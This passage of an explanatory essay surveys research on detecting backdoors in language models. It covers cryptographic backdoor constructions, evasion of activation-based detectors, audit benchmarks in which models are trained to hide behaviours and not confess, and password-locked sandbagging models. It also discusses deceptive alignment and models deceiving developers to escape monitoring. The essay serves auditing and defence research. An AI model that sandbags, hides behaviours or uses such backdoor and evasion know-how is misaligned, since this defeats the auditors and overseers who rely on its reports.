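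Experimental work has mostly monitored the model's internal activity. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) trains detectors to flag unusual activity without assuming that a rare codeword or pattern caused it, and the detectors distinguish unusual from normal activity well on some tasks. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tests whether trusted data can account for the model's behaviour on a given input. *Watch the Weights* (2025) analyses a fine-tuned language model's weights to decide what to monitor, and reports that it caught every use of the backdoors it tested, with few false alarms. These results are encouraging for backdoors that researchers planted by fine-tuning, but they don't show what would happen if an attacker had designed the backdoor to hide from the monitor.

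### Backdoors that come from poisoned data

The impossibility proof assumes that the attacker can write any circuit. An attacker who can only add mislabelled examples to the training data has much less control, because training has to learn the backdoor from those examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that if training can learn the backdoor, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn to recognise the triggers by running the same training procedure. The attacker therefore can't install a backdoor this way if the rule that separates triggers from ordinary inputs is too hard to learn.

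The experiments used four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1023. The easy rule made a list a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. The hard rule used a weighted sum of all 16 numbers modulo 1024, with secret weights, and again checked whether the result was at least 512. The attacker trained on 10,000 triggers, and the defender had equally many labelled examples. Guessing gives 50%:

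| Rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Sixteen secret weights | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly but did no better than chance on new ones. They had memorised examples without learning the rule. Kaneko attributes this to the limits of gradient-based training, because a problem with 16 numbers is too small to be cryptographically hard.

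Three published attacks, which used sentence structure, writing style and word statistics as triggers, gave similar results. The attacker's accuracy was 79% to 90% and the defender's was 80% to 88%.

In these tests the defender already had thousands of inputs correctly labelled as triggers or non-triggers. A bank that has never seen a trigger has no such examples. Kaneko also tried generating the examples by searching the backdoored model for likely triggers. This worked well for triggers combining up to eight secret strings, though the defender needed more examples when there were three or more. With ten strings, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples.

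The theorem also requires the rule to affect training only through the labels. Snoogle can edit the weights or choose the random numbers, so the theorem does not cover its signature and random Fourier backdoors.

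## What do the results imply for audits of trained language models?

An auditor certifying a finished language model has no known trigger to test and usually had no say in how the developer trained the model. Researchers disagree about how much the theorems should worry auditors. Goldwasser and colleagues take the bleakest view, calling their findings "decisive negative results" for current ways of holding outside trainers to account. They write that under standard cryptographic assumptions "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues, who built cryptographic backdoors into transformers (the networks behind today's language models), say their work casts fundamental doubt on attempts to detect backdoors before release.

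Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa note in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that both white-box constructions of 2022 have only one hidden layer. The earlier obfuscation result needs honest models that themselves contain obfuscated circuits, a requirement they consider contrived and far from practical. Goldwasser and colleagues call their own white-box result a proof of concept and leave open whether other popular training algorithms allow the same kind of backdoor. Draguns and colleagues concede that their backdoors aren't completely undetectable to someone who has the weights.

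Most of the disagreement arises because the two sides assume auditors with different access. An auditor who can only query a model can't rule out a backdoor, because a trainer can add a signature check to any model. For an auditor who can read the weights, the proofs of undetectability cover only networks with a frozen random first layer, obfuscated networks, and classifiers with added noise. In each case, the trainer must also deliberately use the cryptographic construction. Nobody has proved that a backdoor can be undetectable in the weights of a language model trained in the ordinary way.

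### What each kind of access reveals

The table compares four constructions. "Hidden" means no efficient test does much better than guessing. Each row includes the access in the rows above it and adds more. The last column assumes a signal weak enough for the theorem to apply.

| Auditor has | Signature checker | Tampered random layer | Obfuscated branch | Signal under added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
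| Queries | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Weights | Visible | Hidden | Hidden among obfuscated models | Hidden among noisy models |
| An honest base model | Visible | Hidden if the layer is new | Hidden among obfuscated models | Change visible, backdoor hidden |
| Training records | Visible | Hidden if the layer is new | Visible if she can repeat the obfuscation | Change visible, backdoor hidden |
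| Control of the random numbers | Visible | Prevented | Visible if she can repeat the obfuscation | Prevented if she supplies the noise |

The signature checker is the clearest reason to give auditors the weights, since queries can't reveal it. An auditor with the weights still has to recognise the checker's circuit among billions of numbers, and Draguns and colleagues present evidence that their versions can be harder to spot than some existing designs. Controlling the random numbers wouldn't help, because the checker doesn't depend on them.

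If the auditor finds the circuit, the bank shouldn't insist on a demonstrated failure before it rejects the model, because the signature is designed to make a demonstration impossible without the signing key. Snoogle might claim that the circuit is a watermark. She can test this by putting her own verification key into a copy of the model and checking whether it approves every loan application she signs, which a watermark wouldn't have to do. She can also ask Snoogle to remove the circuit. The bank would lose nothing, because nobody without the signing key can find an input for which the circuit changes the model's decision.

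If Snoogle has tampered with a random layer, the weights look clean, and even truthful records don't help the auditor detect the tampering. For the statistically undetectable backdoor of 2026, the weights give her a slight advantage over guessing, but hardly any for a single large model. Comparing the model with its base model helps only if Snoogle was supposed to keep the base model's first layer, because the auditor would then notice any change. If Snoogle was free to draw a new layer, the auditor has to supply the random numbers for it herself.

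The auditor can refuse obfuscated networks, which look nothing like ordinary transformers. If she accepts them, a plain copy of the honest network doesn't help her much, because she can only check that the two networks give the same answers on the inputs she tries. She has to repeat the obfuscation herself, using the original circuit and the obfuscator's random numbers. It isn't enough for her to supply the random numbers, because Snoogle could use them to obfuscate a circuit that already contains the backdoor.

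When a signal is hidden under added noise, an auditor who compares the weights with the base model's can tell only that someone changed them, and records of the noise don't help. If the bank has a legitimate reason to want noise in the weights, it should add the noise itself.

The records in the table also have to be genuine, but Snoogle writes them and could leave out a step. An auditor can check them by repeating the training, but large training runs rarely give exactly the same result twice, because parallel processors may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. She would have to decide how large a mismatch to accept, and a small backdoor might cause a mismatch within that limit.

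### Comparing a model with its base

Companies often make a specialised model by fine-tuning a published one, which means training it further on their own data. If Snoogle does this for the bank, the auditor can download the published model and subtract its weights from those of Snoogle's model. A signature checker would show up as extra units, or as large changes where fine-tuning normally makes small ones.

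Some kinds of fine-tuning make this comparison easier. A low-rank adapter, for example, can change each weight matrix in only a small number of directions. In a matrix with 8,192 rows and columns, an unrestricted change has about 67 million free parameters, whereas an adapter of rank 64 has about 1 million. If Snoogle says it used such an adapter, the auditor can calculate the rank of the difference. A rank above 64, after allowing for rounding errors, means that Snoogle made a change it didn't declare. This check wouldn't catch a backdoor that fits within the adapter.

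Full fine-tuning changes almost every weight, so the difference from the base model contains about as many numbers as the model itself, and nobody can write down what an honest difference looks like. But the auditor can produce examples by fine-tuning the base model several times with Snoogle's data and settings, then check whether Snoogle's version stands out. This takes far less computation than training from scratch. Nobody has proved that such a comparison would find a backdoor in a fine-tuned language model, or that a backdoor could escape it.

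Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compared a suspect model with a public model that they assumed to be clean, which they call the anchor. They compared the models' activations, the numbers that layers pass to one another, instead of their weights. They first trained the anchor on around 10,000 ordinary prompts to reproduce the suspect's activations. The anchor learned to imitate the suspect on everyday text but had no chance to learn the hidden behaviour. They then ran both models on other prompts and ranked the prompts by how much the activations differed.

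The test used 518 groups of ten prompts, the same for every suspect model. Another language model rated how closely each group was related to the planted behaviour. The table gives a score for the ten highest-ranked groups, which is 1 if the most relevant groups come first in the right order and 0 if none of the ten is relevant. These are five of the models, ranked by the difference in the direction of their activations:

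| What triggers the behaviour | Score | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| A fixed suffix that unlocks harmful answers (SPY Lab Trojan 5) | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| A fixed marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT" | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| A claim to work for the federal government, with a request for a policy position | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* around the prompt | 0.30 | 0.01 |

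These scores are far better than chance, and an auditor reading the top of the list would often get a useful hint. She is unlikely to have the trigger itself, so the hint comes mainly from prompts that resemble it, which give a much weaker signal. For the Harry Potter model, triggers differed from ordinary prompts by about 204 standard deviations, while near misses differed by only 3.7.

Haselhorst and colleagues say they didn't tailor the prompts to any backdoor. The model that wrote them was never told that backdoors existed. But the researchers also specified by hand a few groups of prompts related to the triggers, arguing that any large collection would contain them. An auditor who knew nothing about the triggers might have left those groups out.

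They also tested an attacker who knows about the method and trains the suspect model to keep its activations close to the anchor's. They report that this couldn't suppress the signal without weakening the backdoor. The attacker trained the activations to match on near misses, and in one version on ordinary prompts too, but not on the trigger itself. The test doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights by hand.

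A signature backdoor would probably defeat the method, because changing one word of a signed prompt makes the signature invalid, and the checker then processes the prompt like any other unsigned text. The anchor might fail to reproduce the checker's internal calculations, but it would then fail on all prompts, so the ranking wouldn't single out any prompt.

All of these comparisons need a trustworthy model to compare with. If Snoogle also trained the base model, it could have planted the backdoor there, and subtracting one set of weights from the other would cancel the backdoor out. Haselhorst and colleagues reduce this problem by allowing an anchor from a different family of models, but the anchor must not share the hidden behaviour. For example, they tested two Chinese models for censorship of political topics, and an anchor trained under the same censorship rules might avoid the same topics.

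### What audits have found

The largest published test of this kind is *AuditBench*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026). They planted 14 behaviours in a language model with 70 billion parameters, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They trained each behaviour in two ways, using either 3,000 conversations that showed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had behaved that way. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models.

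The auditor was a smaller language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the suspect model, and in most tests it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. It audited each model 16 times with each tool. These are some of the averages:

| Additional tool | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second model that writes varied openings for the suspect to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
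| A second model that gets the suspect to write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| A second model that writes the first words of the suspect's answers | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Pushing the suspect's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools in the table need no access to the weights. Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity helped with some models but hindered with others. Having the weights is decisive for the signature checker, but that example shows what the weights could reveal to someone who knows what to look for, whereas AuditBench measures what an automated auditor learned with current tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the auditor sometimes ignored a tool, mistook noise for evidence, or guessed wrong despite good evidence.

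Results also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the audited model. With the best tool, the auditor identified the behaviour in over 80% of attempts on models trained on documents. The tool helped much less on models trained on conversations, and the benefit largely disappeared when training had explicitly penalised confessions. These figures provide little evidence about backdoors with rare triggers, because some of the planted behaviours, such as flattery, appeared in ordinary conversation, and the auditor was allowed a generous ten guesses.

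In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute worked with the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic to set human auditors a harder task. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which performed badly unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but the team gave them strange habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

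The auditors first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and mistaking all three harmless models for sandbaggers. They then received another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and got two right. Random guessing would have averaged two and a half. The sandbaggers were hard to spot partly because the first team had trained them to imitate a weaker model, so their mistakes looked natural.

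Training on a single correct example from the test restored both sandbagging models to full performance. But it didn't reliably identify the sandbaggers, because harmless models sometimes improved too. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than ones that sandbag for reasons of their own. The exercise had only one team of auditors and ten models, counting a practice round, so it can't give reliable detection rates.

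Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that tries to recover the trigger itself. It relies on three properties of models that learned a backdoor from poisoned examples. These models tend to leak those examples when prompted with the formatting marks that normally begin a conversation. Their attention, the mechanism that determines which words influence the next one, processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. And part of the trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. The scanner extracts leaked text, picks out suspicious fragments and ranks them by how strongly they produce these effects.

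Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports that it is effective with few false alarms. The scanner needs the model's weights and works best when the trigger always produces the same response. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that it recovered a working trigger from most, but not all, of six models backdoored to write insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of leaked training examples in one of their own backdoored models.

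Backdoors of this kind are easier to study once a researcher has the trigger. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at Inria in Paris trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters to switch from English to French or German after a fixed sequence. They could separate triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly using the models' internal features. But the features that recognised the trigger did not always control the change of language, so an auditor who disabled one of them might leave the backdoor working.

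### Why these successes don't contradict the theorems

Microsoft's scanner works because a model learns its trigger only approximately during training. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) gives further evidence of this. In the models tested, words that were not in the training trigger also produced harmful answers, and the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

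A signature check has none of these weaknesses. Snoogle doesn't train it on examples, so the model has none to leak. A signature with one wrong bit is invalid, so part of a trigger won't activate the backdoor. The scanner looks for unusual attention by trying candidate triggers, but it would have none to try. So it would probably pass a model with a signature checker, even though someone who inspects the weights for the checker can see it.

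The theorems concern particular pairs of distributions, such as random Fourier networks with and without a backdoor. Microsoft's poisoned models don't come from any of these distributions, so the theorems don't imply that the scanner must fail on them, and finding their triggers doesn't break any cryptographic assumption. Someone who can only add examples to the training data can't install a signature check, and Kaneko's experiments suggest that training wouldn't learn a cryptographically hard trigger rule from examples.

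Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten out of 1,000 models have a learned backdoor and one has a cryptographic backdoor. An audit catches nine of the ten learned backdoors, misses the cryptographic one and raises no false alarms. Before the audit, the chance that a given model has a backdoor is 1.1%. Among the 991 models that pass, it is about 0.2%. The audit has removed most of the risk, but half of the remaining risk comes from the cryptographic backdoor, which it could not have detected. Nobody knows the real numbers, and if attackers learn what the audit looks for, more of them may switch to methods it can't detect.

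### Could training hide a behaviour by itself?

In the cases so far, someone has always planted the backdoor deliberately. ARC is also interested in deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model works out what its training rewards, behaves well while it seems to be in training, and acts differently once it sees signs that training is over. Those signs would act as the trigger. ARC's Jacob Hilton explained in a 2024 talk that this is a concern because current training methods are good at improving a model's average behaviour on familiar inputs, but do not firmly guarantee its worst-case behaviour or its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

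The analogy treats the training process as the attacker, although training has no intent to deceive. ARC acknowledges that an unrestricted attacker always wins, but that any particular restriction on what training can produce may be unrealistic. It concludes that deciding from the weights whether a model is deceptively aligned is computationally infeasible "under worst-case assumptions". This qualification matters because the worst case is a network that someone designed to be unreadable.

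ARC thinks ordinary training is rather unlikely to produce anything as precise as an obfuscated pseudorandom function. It finds a looser kind of hiding much more plausible, since people already struggle to understand how trained networks work. But the proofs don't cover this looser kind. Better tools for interpreting networks might overcome it, whereas no efficient tool can undo proper obfuscation if the cryptographic assumptions hold.

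The analogy with deceptive alignment is also weaker for signature-based backdoors, which depend on a signing key that isn't in the model. A deceptively aligned model would have to recognise the end of training by itself, so no outsider would hold a key. Everything needed to work out its trigger would be in its weights, but an auditor still might not be able to produce the trigger. A capable model could wait for something easy to check and hard to fake, such as the prime factors of a famous large number that nobody has factored. Nobody has shown that training would lead a model to adopt such a condition.

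Training can make a hidden behaviour harder to find without any cryptography. Sheshadri and colleagues did this deliberately by penalising confessions, but it can also happen by accident. Haselhorst and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors survived several kinds of safety training. One kind, training on prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour, could teach the model to hide its trigger better.

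Some of the defences against planted backdoors fit deceptive alignment poorly. The voting defence trains new models on the suspect model's answers, and its guarantee depends on the trigger being random. A deceptively aligned model would reason carefully about when to misbehave, and ARC points out that a new model trained from scratch might develop the same problem. Methods that favour simpler or more regular models might not help either, because they may also favour deceptive strategies.

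Unlike Snoogle, a developer worried about its own model has no reason to falsify the training records, and it can save copies of the model throughout training. The auditor could use these to look for when a suspicious behaviour appeared and what the model was learning at the time. ARC suggests that this information could make detection feasible even if the finished model is obfuscated, just as knowing the attacker's secret key would.

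### What auditors are allowed to see

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Skadden. The requirement is in SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and takes effect in 2028. It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than $10^{26}$ operations, so a loan classifier like Snoogle's would fall far outside it.

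The annual audit checks whether the developer has published and followed a safety framework, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The auditor must receive "all materials reasonably necessary" for that task, including unredacted versions of published documents. The Act defines model weights, but its clause on auditors' access mentions neither weights nor training records. A developer could argue that an auditor can check compliance without them.

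An auditor who wanted the weights might point to another clause, which requires the framework to describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification, including by its own staff. She could argue that checking this protection means comparing the weights with a trusted earlier copy. Even if the developer agreed, it could require her to work on its premises and forbid her to copy anything. She would then depend on the developer's machines for tests that need a lot of computation, and those tests wouldn't catch a backdoor the developer had authorised.

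The Act also requires developers to report certain incidents within 72 hours. These include some in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but the developer can report such an incident only if someone notices the deception.

Voluntary reviews have also relied heavily on documents. To write its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines part of an Anthropic risk report, the evaluation group METR used a version of the report with five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. This material helps METR judge Anthropic's reasoning, but reading documents doesn't correspond to any row of the table. METR also reports a more hands-on exercise, in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal system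 for monitoring misaligned models and found several new weaknesses. They tested the monitoring system and did not search for backdoors in a model.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. What these evaluators could detect depends on whether they may read weights and training records or only talk to staff and query models. Evaluators who are there during training could choose the random numbers that set the starting weights and the order of the training examples, and keep their own copies of the model as it develops, which later auditors can't do. Nobody has shown how to hide a backdoor in a language model by tampering with those random numbers, but choosing them would take the evaluators almost no effort.
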